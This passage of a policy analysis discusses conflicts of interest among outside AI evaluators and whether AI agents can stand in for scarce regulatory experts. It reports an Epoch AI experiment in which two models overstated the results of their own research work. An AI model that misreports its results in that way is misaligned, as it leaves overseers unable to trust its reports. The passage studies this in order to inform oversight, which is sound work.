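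Outsiders can learn more from a redacted report if it states whether anything important was removed. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. Readers who trust METR can then rely on the report without seeing the redacted material, but confidential work leaves no public track record on which to base that trust. The European AI Office asks how such work could count towards an evaluator's reputation.

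Money creates a conflict of interest even when an evaluator is free to publish. Anthropic pays Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, directly, while non-profits would use their own funds, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should be embedded in a company with which they do other significant business. Accenture is a poor choice by that standard, because it also runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks more like helping a customer than checking on one, though Goodfire reportedly refused an offer of more than $5 billion to become part of OpenAI.

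METR is in a stronger position. It raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, about seven times the American testing center's yearly appropriation. But it discloses that the companies still give it free use of their models, and it can't do its most valuable work if they deny it access. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the companies' industry body, described outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and supplement the companies' own expertise "where appropriate". For now, the companies decide when outside assessments are appropriate.

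If a regulator assigned and paid the evaluators, companies could no longer choose who evaluates them, but this would not increase the number of evaluators. METR also gives technical help to the European AI Office and works with Britain's institute, so if all three reach the same judgement about a model, they may not have reached it independently.

### Whether AI can supply the missing expertise

If experts are scarce and their knowledge goes out of date, an agency might ask AI to do some of the work. UK AISI's 2026 job advert, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, already requires applicants to be able to direct AI agents and check the quality of their work. It also mentions building "auditing agents", which examine other models. With such tools, one evaluator might review thousands of transcripts, more than a team of people could read.

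An experiment by Epoch AI shows the limits of relying on AI models for research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch asked two models to invent a way of training AI as good as a recent human method they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

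Epoch's experiment tested whether AI models could invent a training method, which demands more than most regulatory work. Regulators mostly need to apply what others already know, so the newer models' familiarity with the method, which spoiled the test, would be an advantage in an adviser. Models are also improving so fast that the scores may soon be out of date.

The overstatement is more worrying for a regulator than the low scores. Epoch could catch it because it had the human result to compare with and staff who could read the experiments. An agency without experts would see only a confident report. AI is most useful to such an agency on tasks whose results are easy to verify, such as whether an agent retrieved a hidden piece of text from a protected network. The agency most needs help deciding whether a safety case is convincing, but AI is least useful for that.

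AI does little to overcome secrecy either. An official can't use a model to learn about an incident that a developer has kept secret unless someone gives the model the records. The best models also come from the companies under examination, so a regulator might use a developer's model to judge that developer's safety. The regulator could compare answers from several companies' models, but models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistakes.
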